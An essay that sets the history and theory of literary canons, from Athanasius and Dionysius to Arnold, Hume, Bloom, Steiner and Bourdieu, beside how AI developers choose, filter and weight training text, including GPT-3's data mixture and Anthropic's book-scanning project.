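# Choosing the best texts for AI models: canons, taste and authority

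## What a canon is and how texts are chosen for an AI model

A canon is a limited set of works that an institution or a community treats as the best of their kind, or as the measure for other works. The books of the Bible are a canon. The term also applies, more loosely, to the writers whom European and American universities long expected every educated person to know, such as Homer, Dante and Shakespeare. The companies and laboratories that build AI language models now make comparable selections when they decide which texts to train a model on, which of those to repeat, and which answers count as good. Matthew Arnold, the Victorian poet and critic, hoped that the best writing of the past would give readers a lasting standard of excellence. Whether a selection made for a machine can supply such a standard, or only fixes the taste of the few people who made it, depends a good deal on what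 they select and at which point.

### The measuring rod and the closed list

The word "canon" comes from the Greek *kanôn*, which goes back to a Semitic word for a reed. A straight reed can serve as a ruler, and Greek writers came to use the word for a ruler metaphorically. According to the encyclopedia entry *Canon*, they applied it to norms in grammar, music, ethics and sculpture, and to tables in the sciences. The entry distinguishes two senses that have competed ever since. A canon can be a rule for judging things or a fixed list of the things that have met the rule.

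Ancient teachers of rhetoric used "canon" to mean a rule. For Dionysius of Halicarnassus, who worked in Rome under Augustus, a canon was a model for students to imitate. He considered Lysias the best canon of Attic Greek and Plato the canon of correct usage. *Challenging the Canon of the Ten Attic Orators* (de Jonge, 2022) points out that the word in this sense could describe a single orator but not a selection of orators.

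The closed list is a Christian development. In 367 Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria, sent out a letter that named twenty-two books of the Old Testament and the twenty-seven of the New, and ordered, "Let no one add to these". The letter, which Bible Researcher's *Athanasius on the Canon* prints in Greek and English, sorts texts into three grades: the canonical books; a few others, including Judith and Tobit, that newcomers to the faith may usefully read; and the apocryphal writings, which Athanasius attributes to heretics. The biblical scholar Lee Martin McDonald, in a passage that Scriptural Mormonism (2024) reproduces, thinks Athanasius was probably the first to use the word "canon" for a closed body of sacred literature, and warns against assuming that every other church leader agreed with the list.

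According to EBSCO's *The Literary Canon*, a body of secular classics gradually grew up beside scripture from the Renaissance on, though nobody ever settled its membership as precisely. The word "canon" came into use for literature in 1768, when the classicist David Ruhnken wrote that two scholars of ancient Alexandria had admitted only ten Greek orators "into the canon". He said they had noticed that a great crowd of writers could do good literature more harm than good, which is roughly the reason engineers now give for filtering the web. De Jonge shows that the ancient evidence does not support this story, and that rival lists of six, ten or twelve orators circulated for centuries.

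### Canon, archive and corpus

Any canon is surrounded by a far larger body of writing that people keep but pay little attention to. In *Canon and Archive*, Assmann compares the two to a museum's paintings, some on display and many more in the cellar. The canon is the part of the past that a culture keeps rereading, teaching and performing, while the archive is the part it only stores. Works can move between them, since a celebrated author can be forgotten and a scholar can revive a forgotten one. Assmann treats canon and archive as two functions of memory, but here it is simpler to treat the archive as everything that survives in writing and a canon as a small selection from it.

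Being chosen for a canon also helped texts survive. De Jonge notes that scribes copied the approved orators more often than their rivals, and most of the Greek speeches that survive are by men on the list of ten.

Rodrigues (2016) reports in *Raw data on getting the raw data* that the Stanford Literary Lab, a group that studies literature by computer, distinguishes the published (every book that ever came out), the archive (what libraries and others have preserved, and increasingly digitise) and the corpus (the digitised text that researchers assemble). In AI, the corpus is the text on which developers train a model. It is much smaller than the archive and vastly larger than any canon.

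A training corpus also differs from a literary canon in that inclusion can be counted. In *Popularity/Prestige*, a later pamphlet from the same lab, Porter (2018) asks what literary works are in when they are in the canon. A scriptural canon is a list, but the literary canon is a vaguer mix of syllabuses, anthologies and publishers' catalogues. A model trains on each text a countable number of times, and for most texts in existence that number is zero.

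### How a text reaches a model

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) traces this idea back several decades. The model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it processes a huge corpus and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Every text in the corpus therefore changes the parameters a little, and a repeated text changes them each time it appears.

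Suppose a retired harbour pilot puts an essay about tides on a personal website. The essay can affect a model only if someone collects it. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public collection of pages that automatic programs have copied from the open web. If the pilot had left the essay in a desk drawer, it would still belong to the archive in the widest sense, but no model would be trained on it.

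Developers throw away most of the text they collect. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe how OpenAI built GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, which was exceptionally large at the time. They began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, covering 2016 to 2019, and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over one per cent. Their quality filter, a program that scores documents, favoured pages that resembled a reference set of texts the team already rated highly. The pilot's essay therefore gets through if it looks enough like those texts, and the filter does not directly check whether it is right about tides.

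The team also removed near-copies from the web text, then decided for itself which texts the model should see more than once. When scribes copied books by hand, by contrast, the number of copies was a rough measure of how much people valued a work.

### Repetition: the case of GPT-3

Besides the filtered web, Brown and colleagues used four smaller sources: English Wikipedia, two collections of books from the internet, and WebText2, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Reference texts of this kind were a canon in both of the old senses. They were the measuring rod the filter used to judge other text, and they were a list of approved works that were themselves included in the corpus.

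The five sources together held about 500 billion tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. The team wrote that "datasets we view as higher-quality are sampled more frequently", so the sources were not drawn on in proportion to their size. The published mixture is below, and the second column of figures is each source's size divided by the total.

| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Share of available text | Share of training | Passes through the source |
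|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The number of passes can be calculated from the other columns. The model goes through a source *rS*/*S₁* times, where *S* is the total number of tokens in training, *r* is the share that the source receives and *S₁* is the size of the source in tokens. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses the same arithmetic in a more extreme case, where training repeats a source of under a billion tokens many times alongside a random sample of a web collection of over a trillion tokens.

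For Common Crawl, 60 per cent of 300 billion is 180 billion. Dividing that by 410 billion gives 0.44, so a page that survived the filter had less than an even chance of appearing in training. For Wikipedia, 9 billion divided by 3 billion gives 3. The published figure is 3.4, and rounding can explain the gap (the shares are rounded too, and add up to 101 per cent). Dividing 3.4 by 0.44 gives about 7.7, so page for page, Wikipedia had nearly eight times the exposure of the filtered web. Common Crawl still supplied some twenty times as many words as Wikipedia in total.

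The figure of 2.9 passes through WebText2 is inconsistent with its share of training, which comes to 66 billion tokens, or about 3.5 passes through 19 billion. On either figure, WebText2 was among the most favoured sources. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) says it consisted of pages linked to in Reddit posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval from other users. These pages therefore supplied more than a fifth of GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 was probably never trained on the pilot's essay if it reached the corpus only through Common Crawl, but a link in one Reddit post with at least three karma would have included it in training about three times.

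However, the factor of 7.7 compares how often the model read the texts, not how much it learned from them. A model learns less from each repetition of a text, and past a certain point it starts to memorise the wording instead of learning anything it can use elsewhere. Brown and colleagues knowingly accepted a little memorisation in exchange for better text. In *SmolLM2*, an account of a small open model from the company Hugging Face, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) report that they tried to stay near a recommended limit of four or five passes for most sources. One mathematical collection stopped yielding gains after roughly ten passes.

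### After pretraining

According to Ben Allal and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model the structure of language and a store of facts. It also takes far more text than it did in 2020. SmolLM2 has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, more than 35 times as many as GPT-3. A small collection of excellent texts makes little difference when mixed into that much data, so developers often save it for a shorter, later stage called midtraining, although Ben Allal and colleagues count this stage as the last part of pretraining. Midtraining shifts the model towards the fields and kinds of writing in the saved texts.

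The shift can be large for the amount of text involved. To compare collections of mathematical web pages, the SmolLM2 team took a model already trained on 3 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, 60 billion of them from the collection under test. They compared an existing collection, InfiMM-WebMath, with the strictest version of their own FineMath, which had been filtered to keep only pages with clear reasoning at school level. The model trained on FineMath scored twice as high as the one trained on InfiMM-WebMath on a test of school word problems, and six times as high on a harder mathematics test, although the mathematical text amounted to about two per cent of the text the model had already been trained on. This is good evidence that late selection matters for a skill with checkable answers, at least in a small model, but not that it matters for prose style or judgement, which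 have no such test.

If the pilot's essay explains tides step by step, developers might use it in midtraining too. They won't use it after that, because in post-training they mostly select answers. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it gets, and may well follow a question about tides with three more questions. Developers therefore train it on requests paired with good replies, written by people or other models. These examples teach the model to respond, and also how long, formal and confident a response should be.

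Preference data comes last, and choosing it affects the model's habits more than the range of texts it learns from. A person or a model compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and further training makes answers of that sort more probable. One answer might explain the tides through a pilot's story of a bad night in the Bristol Channel, and the other in five numbered points. If raters regularly choose the numbered points, the model will tend to produce them, even though it still has the pilot's way of writing from earlier training.

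People apply some standard at each of these points, and it can fail in largely unrelated ways. It may be unsound, so that the texts it ranks highest are no better than those it discards. It may be sound at first but go out of date, as literary reputations do, while the models trained on it remain in use. Even a sound and steady standard might fail to pass on the values its defenders prize, if a model learns the style of exemplary texts without the judgement behind them. Even if the standard does all its defenders hope, someone has to set it. For the models described here, that meant Reddit users, Wikipedia editors, the engineers who chose the weights and, increasingly, other models, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same taste.

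## The case for selecting the best

In *Culture and Anarchy* (1869), Matthew Arnold wanted readers to know "the best which has been thought and said in the world" so that they could turn "a stream of fresh and free thought" on their "stock notions and habits", which he believed the English followed "staunchly but mechanically". The first phrase, which is only half of Arnold's thought, now appears mostly in arguments over university reading lists. F. R. Leavis and Harold Bloom, who defended the canon in the following century, wanted rather different things from it, and the engineers who buy books for language models have yet another purpose.

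### What the best is for

Arnold cared more about what reading does to a person than about which books are on the list. He wrote that someone who reads only letters and newspapers but still applies good ideas to his own habits "has got culture". He did not count a smattering of Greek and Latin as culture if its owner used it as a badge of class.

Arnold described from his own experience how the questioning works. He had long been influenced by Benjamin Franklin's common sense when he came across Franklin's plan for modernising the Book of Job. In the King James Bible Satan asks, "Doth Job fear God for nought?", but in Franklin's version he asks whether Job's good conduct comes from "mere personal attachment and affection". Arnold was relieved to find that there was more to humanity than Franklin's good sense. Jeremy Bentham's influence on him ended in much the same way, when he read in the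 *Deontology* that Socrates and Plato had been "talking nonsense". Both times Arnold noticed a modern authority's limits by comparing it with an old text. He quoted "Be not ye called Rabbi!" to mean that a cultivated reader sooner or later moves on from every master.

He also distrusted institutions that claim to keep the standard. He had blamed some faults of English writing on the lack of a body like the French Academy, and critics concluded that he wanted to found one. He answered by imagining its members: Lord Stanhope, the Bishop of Oxford, Mr Gladstone, the Dean of Westminster and others like them. The public, he thought, would soon tire of them all. An English academy would recruit from English society and so share the faults it was meant to cure. Much the same argument applies to a committee that picks texts for a model.

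Arnold was still not a relativist. He refused to take whatever each "raw person" likes as the rule, and wanted to find out what is beautiful and then get the raw person to like it. He also thought reading improved conduct, and gave Shakespeare more credit than the hymn writer Isaac Watts for having done something to "moralise and ennoble" English statesmen. He did some canon-making himself, opening his preface by asking the Society for Promoting Christian Knowledge to bring back Bishop Wilson's *Maxims*, a book so neglected that a distinguished scientist had supposed Arnold made the bishop up. He adds that readers will leave aside whatever in it no longer suits them.

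In a later essay, "The Study of Poetry" (1880), Arnold came closer to treating the canon as a standard for measuring other work. He advised readers to keep some lines of the great masters in mind and use them as a touchstone for other poetry. GPT-3's quality filter similarly compared web pages with a reference set. But Arnold warned that the other poetry need not resemble the touchstones, and may be very unlike them. The filter's designers could not build in that warning, because such a filter scores pages only by their resemblance to the reference set.

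Leavis, a critic who taught at Cambridge, took up Arnold's cause with much less hope in his 1930 pamphlet *Mass Civilisation and Minority Culture*. He thought that in any period only "a very small minority" can judge art and literature at first hand and unprompted. A somewhat larger minority can recognise a sound judgement once someone else has made it. Everyone else takes values on trust, and Leavis compared accepted opinions to a paper currency with very little gold behind it. The few who can judge keep alive the "most perishable parts of tradition", including the language itself, and the rest of society depends on them for its sense that one thing is worth more than another. Leavis believed that films, popular newspapers and advertising were cutting this minority off from any influence. Like Arnold, he disliked committees, and he criticised the new book clubs, which chose titles for their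 subscribers.

Leavis's comparison with money fits a training corpus well. Much of what a model reads about *Middlemarch* is probably second-hand, such as study guides, lists of novels to read before you die, and reviews that draw on other reviews. A Reddit user who votes for a link may have judged the page or may just be passing on its reputation. If Leavis was right, adding more of this text is like printing more paper money without adding gold to back it. However, he gave outsiders no way to identify the minority whose judgment he trusted, and a developer who wanted to follow him would need one.

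Bloom, who taught literature at Yale, published *The Western Canon* in 1994, while American universities were arguing over whether to widen their reading lists. In extracts reprinted in New Learning Online's *Bloom on the Western Canon*, he insists that a writer breaks into the canon "only by aesthetic strength", which he defines as a mixture of figurative language, originality, cognitive power, knowledge and exuberant diction. Professors do not confer this strength, and Bloom says Milton was canonised by Milton himself, and then by the poets who came after him, from Marvell and Dryden to Keats. The test he gives readers is whether a work demands rereading.

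Bloom denied that deep reading in the canon makes anyone a better or worse person, or a more useful citizen. He thought it teaches readers to talk to themselves, to use their solitude and to face their own deaths. Bowman's *Canon Fodder* quotes a harsher passage, in which Bloom predicts that people who read the canon to form their moral or political values "will become monsters of selfishness and exploitation". That prediction is surely too strong, and Bloom offers no evidence for it there, but it shows how far he was from thinking of great books as moral instruction.

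Bloom's reason for having a canon is that life is short and there is more to read than ever, so every book reread pushes out another. He put the Western canon at well over three thousand books, already more than one person can master. At 100,000 words each, three thousand books come to 300 million words, or roughly 400 million tokens. That is about an eighth of the English Wikipedia text used to train GPT-3, and little more than a tenth of one per cent of all the text GPT-3 processed in training. A developer could include Bloom's whole canon and repeat it four times with little extra computation. So the shortage of time, which is the plainest argument for a short list, mostly doesn't apply to models. Developers still have to decide how much weight to give the best texts against everything else, which Bloom had no need to consider.

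The three critics therefore give very uneven support to training a model on great books in the hope of giving it good values. Leavis supports the idea most, because he thought the standards in literature were also standards for living, and that they die out unless someone hands them on. Arnold supports it only partly. He expected the best reading to improve people by getting them into the habit of questioning what they already believed, whereas a model that repeated the approved sentiments of the great books on demand would be following them mechanically. Bloom does not support it at all, though his canon might still be good training material for other reasons, such as range of expression.

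### Hume's true judges

All three critics assumed that some readers judge better than others. David Hume had argued for this in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), and philosophers still start from his essay when they discuss whether a judgment of a poem can be right or wrong.

Hume begins by admitting that tastes differ even more than they seem to. Everybody praises elegance and condemns bombast, but people apply those words to different works. He then gives the sceptic a fair hearing. An opinion can be false, because it concerns something outside the mind. A feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so if beauty is a matter of feeling, nobody's feeling can be mistaken and there is no point in arguing. Hume accepts that beauty is not a quality in objects. He refuses the conclusion, because nobody holds to it when the gap between two works is wide. Someone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet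 and translator of the previous century, level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who called a molehill as high as Tenerife. (Hume's other example of an obvious gap puts Joseph Addison far above John Bunyan. Plenty of readers would now reverse it, which is awkward for an argument that depends on the gap being obvious.)

Hume next compares judging works to perceiving colours and flavours. People take an object's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, although colour too depends on the perceiver. A man with a fever cannot judge flavours. Hume argues that certain features of works are likewise naturally fitted to please human beings, but do so reliably only when the reader is in good condition. Critics learn from experience which features these are. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and he still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, when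 the effects of fashion and patronage had had time to fade.

Hume then lists five marks of a critic in good condition. *Delicacy* is the ability to notice every ingredient in a work, however faint. He illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other apart from a slight taste of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. *Practice* means long acquaintance with the particular art. *Comparison* means having met many kinds and degrees of excellence, since a person who knows only the coarsest ballads will admire them. *Freedom from prejudice* requires critics to set aside their own circumstances, and any friendship or quarrel with the author, and take the position of the author's intended audience.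 *Good sense* lets them see how the parts of a work serve its purpose and helps keep prejudice in check.

Hume concedes that very few people have all five qualities. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of those who do, wherever they are found. Even an excellent judge has private weaknesses, and agreement among several judges helps to remove them. Hume also accepts that some disagreement is nobody's fault. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age, and readers feel more at home with the manners of their own time and country. Hume is less tolerant on morals, and thinks a poem is worse if it depicts vicious conduct without any sign of blame. Bloom's purely aesthetic standard excludes such a rule.

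Critics have long charged that Hume's essay is circular, because it defines good works as those that true judges approve, and seems to define true judges as the people who approve good works. Peter Kivy replied in "Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle" (1967) that at least delicacy, good sense and freedom from prejudice can be recognised without reference to good art. A person can show delicacy in judging wine, for example, or fairness in a quarrel between neighbours. Practice and comparison are harder to recognise independently, because they seem to require experience of good works. One possible answer is that they only require a wide range of works, good and bad, which a critic can read without knowing in advance which are which.

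Jerrold Levinson thought the circle was the lesser difficulty. In "Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem" (2002), he asked why a reader who is not an ideal critic, and is happy with thrillers, should care what ideal critics enjoy. His answer starts from masterworks, which have pleased people across many generations and cultures. They can be identified by their survival, without a panel of critics. An ideal critic is someone who can appreciate masterworks and can therefore tell which other works, including new ones, offer comparable rewards. The reader of thrillers has a reason to listen because the critic knows both kinds of pleasure and is a reliable guide to experiences the reader would find more worth having.

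This breaks the circle, but it relies heavily on the test of time. The survival of *Paradise Lost* is good evidence of its quality if it lasted because it kept pleasing people, but evidence only of what schools chose to teach if it lasted because they kept setting it. Pierre Bourdieu and Barbara Herrnstein Smith made roughly this complaint well before Levinson wrote.

The key in the cask let anyone confirm that Sancho's kinsmen were right about the wine, even without their palate. Only some kinds of training text allow such a check. School word problems have correct answers, which is how the SmolLM2 team could show that one collection of mathematical pages was better than another. There is no similar way to confirm a judgment of *Middlemarch*. Hume's substitute was a set of general principles, drawn from works that everyone already admires, which a critic can use to prove a bad judge wrong,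 but this succeeds only if the judge admires the same works.

### Steiner's objection

George Steiner, a critic whose Jewish family escaped from Paris to New York in 1940, raised the hardest case against Arnold's hopes in the preface to *Language and Silence* (1967). He wrote that a man could spend his evening with Goethe, Rilke or Schubert and report for work at Auschwitz the next morning. Steiner expressly had Arnold in mind as a late representative of the belief that culture makes people humane. He also dismissed as "cant" the claim that such a man must have read Goethe without understanding him.

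In "To Civilize Our Gentlemen", another essay in the same book, Steiner suggests that long training in imaginary suffering may use up a reader's capacity to respond to real suffering, until the cry in the poem sounds more urgent than the cry in the street. If so, literature can do harm as well as fail to prevent it. Steiner still spent the rest of his career teaching and defending the classics, so he evidently did not think this was a reason to stop reading them.

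Bloom can agree with him. Time's *Hurrah for Dead White Males*, a review of *The Western Canon*, quotes his view that the study of literature "will not save any individual". Bloom never claimed that reading the canon makes people good, so his defence of it is no weaker if it doesn't.

Steiner's example is harder to answer for defenders who did promise that great books make people better. They can point out that it refutes only a guarantee. To show that reading Goethe has no good effect, Steiner would need to know whether Goethe's readers joined in the killing more or less often than similar Germans who had not read him, and he gives no such figures. Great books might still make cruelty somewhat rarer. That is a fair reply, but it is a much smaller claim than Arnold's, and its defenders have no figures either.

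An Arnoldian can also argue that the camp officer read Goethe without acquiring culture in Arnold's sense, because he treated Goethe as a possession and never used the reading to question his stock notions. This answer is better than Steiner allows, because Arnold defined culture by its effect on habits decades before the camps existed, so he didn't devise the definition to meet this objection. But if reading counts as culture only when it changes a person for the better, then "culture improves people" is true by definition and doesn't help anyone choose books.

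I think Leavis comes off worst, and the report's question depends partly on him.

Germany before 1933 had the cultivated minority he asked for, with high standards and considerable prestige, and it did not keep the standards of the age from collapsing. He could reply that the minority had already lost its influence to mass politics and the popular press, but that would mean a minority's standards protect a society only while the society is willing to listen. Nobody could test how different books would have changed the German middle class, but experimenters can train two copies of a language model on different books and compare how they behave.

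### "All the books in the world"

Engineers make a more modest case for selecting the best, and court papers have made part of it public. In January 2023 a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggested that books could teach a model "how to write well" rather than the "low quality internet speak" it would learn from the web. Saueurs quotes both phrases in *Project Panama* and adds that books appealed to the company because they were professionally edited and uncontaminated by AI.

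Project Panama began about a year later. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) excerpts the *Washington Post*'s account of this internal plan to "destructively scan all the books in the world". Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had helped create Google's book-scanning project, and bought millions of books, often in batches of tens of thousands, from dealers such as Better World Books and World of Books. Contractors sliced off the spines, scanned the pages and sent the paper for recycling. Within about a year the company had spent tens of millions of dollars.

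Even so, the plan could only have reached a small part of its target. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) reports the company's estimate that the world contains about 130 million different books. In a proposal, one scanning contractor mentioned converting between 500,000 and two million books in six months. At the higher rate, scanning them all would take more than thirty years.

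The papers became public because three authors sued Anthropic. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that training on the books was lawful, as was scanning books the company had bought. He also held that Anthropic had no right to build a library from more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion.

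Alsup also wrote that the company came to value books with "well-curated facts", well-organised analysis and captivating stories, and above all "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of". He thought it could have managed without them by paying staff to write good examples, paying engineers to improve bad ones, or spending more on computing, but that having "canonical texts to draw upon helped". The passage needs some care as evidence because Anthropic had asked for judgment without a trial. Alsup therefore had to draw inferences in the authors' favour, and he expressly accepted their view that the company chose their books for expressive qualities.

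The meaning of "canonical" has also shifted here. The plaintiffs were Andrea Bartz, whose novels include *The Lost Night*; Charles Graeber, who wrote *The Good Nurse*, a true story of medicine and murder; and Kirk Wallace Johnson, whose *The Feather Thief* is about a natural history heist. Their books are professional, well edited and contemporary, and nobody in the case needed to claim that they would last as long as Homer's poems. In Alsup's account they serve as patterns to imitate, which is what Dionysius of Halicarnassus meant when he called Lysias a canon of Attic Greek.

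In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) revealed more of the reasoning. The public version of the authors' brief already contained the phrase "fiction books improve prose". Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, deciding which passages Anthropic could keep secret, released a companion phrase, "[M]ath/science books improve coding". She let the company withhold an expert's figure for how much computing the books saved. The public therefore knows that Anthropic tested what books do for a model, and roughly what it concluded, but cannot check the size of the effect. She also mentioned a planning memo from when the data team had four people, far fewer than the academy Arnold imagined.

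Buying every book is very different from choosing great ones. Bloom's three thousand titles would make up well under one per cent of even a million scanned books. The rest would include tax guides, diet books, forgotten thrillers and manuals for obsolete software. Someone judged nearly all of these books worth the cost of printing, and often an editor went over the sentences. A company that scans them all is relying on publishers as a filter. That filter removes a good deal of careless writing, but it does not rank *Middlemarch* above a competent airport novel or guarantee that a book is true or wise. Buying second-hand filters the books further, since dealers can only sell what earlier readers bought and then gave up.

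One practical reason for setting the bar this low is that models need more books than any list of masterpieces contains. Alsup noted that a model trained on books alone would need millions, and that even one trained mostly on other text would need hundreds of thousands.

The selection made after scanning looks more like the making of a canon. According to Alsup's order, engineers browsed the books and their catalogue records to learn each book's language and subject and whether its author was famous, among other things. They copied the subsets they believed best for training, then revised their choices after trying more, fewer and different books. Two models received different selections, each a fraction of the books scanned from print. The aim was to improve Claude's performance for paying customers. In a way this procedure is more honest than Hume's, because engineers can drop a book that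 does not help, whatever its reputation. But the company can only judge whether a book helps by what it measures, and somebody still has to decide what counts as better prose.

Hume's five marks are a fair way to judge the editors on whom this selection depends. A good editor has had plenty of practice, has compared many manuscripts and probably notices small faults that other readers miss. Editors are less clearly free from prejudice, because they have to think about what will sell and tend to know the kinds of people who write the books they publish. Their approval is good evidence that a page is clear and competent, but much weaker evidence about the manuscripts they turned down, which will never be scanned.

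## The case that selection enforces one group's taste

The Latin word *classicus* first described people. Roman citizens voted in order of wealth, and the *classici* were the richest. In the second century Aulus Gellius applied the word to writers whose Latin he thought worth copying. A French dictionary of 1690 defined classics as the authors people read in classrooms, a sense based on a false etymology. *Literary Classics* (Glinoer, 2025) presents this as a history of vocabulary, but the true derivation from wealth and the false one from school together resemble the theory of taste that the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Arnold, Leavis and Bloom assumed that some people read better than others. Bourdieu asked where those people got their taste, and concluded that most of them got it from their parents and that schools then certified it as merit.

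### From family manners to merit

In *Forms of Capital*, Bourdieu began with the fact that children of different social classes do unequally well at school. He objected that both the commonsense explanation, natural ability, and economists' focus on how much money families and states spent on education left out what children learn at home. Families also hand down cultural capital, his term for the knowledge, manners and credentials that bring social advantage, and he thought it came in three forms.

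Embodied capital is what a person has absorbed, such as an accent, a vocabulary or an ease in front of paintings. It takes years to acquire, and nobody can acquire it for someone else, which is why Bourdieu compares it to a suntan. Objectified capital consists of things like books, pictures and instruments. A rich man can buy a Cézanne, but to see much in it he must either learn how or pay someone who knows. Institutionalised capital means qualifications. A graduate keeps the degree even after forgetting most of the course, whereas a self-taught reader may have to prove her learning whenever it comes up.

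The home matters so much because its influence begins before school. A child whose parents talk about pictures at supper accumulates embodied capital without trying or noticing. She then finds lessons easy at school, and her teachers mistake what her parents gave her for talent because there is no record of the transfer. Bourdieu called this "the best hidden form of hereditary transmission of capital". In a passage excerpted in New Learning Online's *Pierre Bourdieu on Cultural Capital*, he adds that schools work best on pupils who already know high culture from home, and so tend "to reinforce and to consecrate" the initial inequalities.

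Teachers make matters worse by looking down on what they teach. Bourdieu (1984), in *Distinction*, notes that they will dismiss hard-won knowledge of a painting as "scholastic" or "pedantic", and prefer direct experience and simple delight. Pupils who learned about paintings from a textbook show the knowledge that teachers dismiss, which puts them at a disadvantage to those who grew up with paintings and can show delight.

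Examinations then make the result official. Candidates' performances usually differ only slightly from one to the next, so a single mark may separate the last candidate who passes from the first who fails. Only the candidate who passes receives a title, which lasts for life.

Bourdieu called this sort of official act consecration, and he meant the religious overtone. When a recognised institution declares something to be of high value, people see it differently, much as believers see the bread differently after the priest has blessed it. He quotes two people on nakedness in the theatre. One thought nothing could be obscene at the Paris Opéra, where even naked dancers kept "an inviolable purity". The other complained that in the musical *Hair* the nakedness "fails to be symbolic". Bourdieu thinks the standing of the theatre accounts for much of the difference, though the choreography might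 also account for some of it.

He also held that tastes are "perhaps first and foremost distastes". People who have to justify a preference generally do it by criticizing other people's. This follows from his economics, in which skills and tastes bring an advantage when they are scarce. Being able to read is an advantage where most people can't, and a taste for Bach distinguishes someone only while others lack it. Cultivated listeners drop a piece once it becomes too popular, as they did with the waltzes of Johann Strauss.

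### What 1,217 French people liked

The evidence in *Distinction*, first published in French in 1979, comes mainly from a questionnaire that Bourdieu and his colleagues gave to 692 people in 1963 and another 525 in 1967–68. Respondents picked their three favourite pieces of music from a list of sixteen and their three favourite singers from a list of twelve. The table gives the percentage who chose each of Strauss's *Blue Danube*, Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, the light pop singer Petula Clark, and Georges Brassens, who wrote literary songs for voice and guitar.

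| Class and schooling | People | *Blue Danube* | *Well-Tempered Clavier* | Petula Clark | Georges Brassens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working class, primary or trade certificate at most | 143 | 65 | 1 | 31 | 38 |
| Middle class, primary or trade certificate at most | 243 | 64 | 1.5 | 29 | 41 |
| Middle class, lower secondary certificate or above | 335 | 27 | 8 | 19 | 47.5 |
| Upper class, lower secondary certificate or above | 432 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 74 |
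| Upper class, most selective degrees (part of the row above) | 71 | 11.5 | 29.5 | 3 | 90 |

The top and bottom rows differ enormously, but class explains less of the difference than the layout suggests. Middle-class people who left school early chose almost exactly as workers did. The large drop in votes for the *Blue Danube* comes between middle-class people with little schooling and those with more. Bourdieu wrote that taste was most closely linked to education and only secondarily to the father's occupation. He found it remarkable that the link with education held even for subjects schools hardly taught, such as jazz and the cinema.

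"Legitimate taste", Bourdieu's term for a preference for the most prestigious works, was also rare. Seven in ten people with the best degrees in France left the *Well-Tempered Clavier* out of their three choices. It was most popular among university teachers and artists, about a third of whom chose it, compared with 4 per cent of business owners, most of whom had more money. The taste Bourdieu ranks highest therefore belongs largely to the people who set and mark examinations, and not simply to the rich, which fits his theory rather well.

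Critics have long suspected Bourdieu of reading too much into small differences. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson used as an example his contrast between intellectuals who like Kandinsky and bourgeois who like Renoir. In Bourdieu's survey, people in the professions were the most likely to choose Kandinsky (10 per cent) and also Renoir (61 per cent). Brisson (2021), in *La distinction culturelle chez les adolescents*, concedes the point about the two painters but considers it marginal. He and a colleague ran the significance tests that Bourdieu had left out, and about two thirds of the differences between the three classes were significant. They also ran 2,800 tests comparing eight occupational groups within the middle and upper classes, and 43 per cent were significant, where chance alone would give about 5 per cent. Teachers and artists differed from business owners on 62 questions out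 of 100, although Bourdieu put both groups in the upper class.

The pattern is therefore real, at least for France in the 1960s, but social background does not fully explain taste, even there. Brisson found that among French teenagers, the personality trait of openness predicted an interest in form and style better than social background did. But openness varied strongly with background, so it may partly measure the same thing.

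### Who learns to read, and what survives

American literature professors were already arguing over whose books belonged on the syllabus when Bourdieu's ideas reached their departments. John Guillory, who drew on Bourdieu, thought both sides had misunderstood what a syllabus does. In *Cultural Capital* (1993), he objected that reformers treated it like a parliament in which each social group should have seats. He argued that adding a woman to the reading list or removing her does not change how much power women readers have. Porter quotes his central claim, that the particular authors in the canon play a minor part and "the far larger role belongs to the school itself", because schools control who learns to read and write in the ways that count.

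Guillory's history supports his argument. The older canon contains few women mainly because, for centuries, few women received the education needed to write an epic or a tragedy, rather than because selectors rejected their work. He emphasizes Thomas Gray's "Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard", in which the poet imagines that some "mute inglorious Milton" may lie among the buried villagers. Changing the syllabus could not have helped such a villager, because he needed someone to teach him to read.

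Guillory added that literature was losing its value as cultural capital anyway, because managers and engineers advance through technical knowledge and don't need to have read Milton. If he was right, the fight over the canon intensified as literature became less useful for gaining status.

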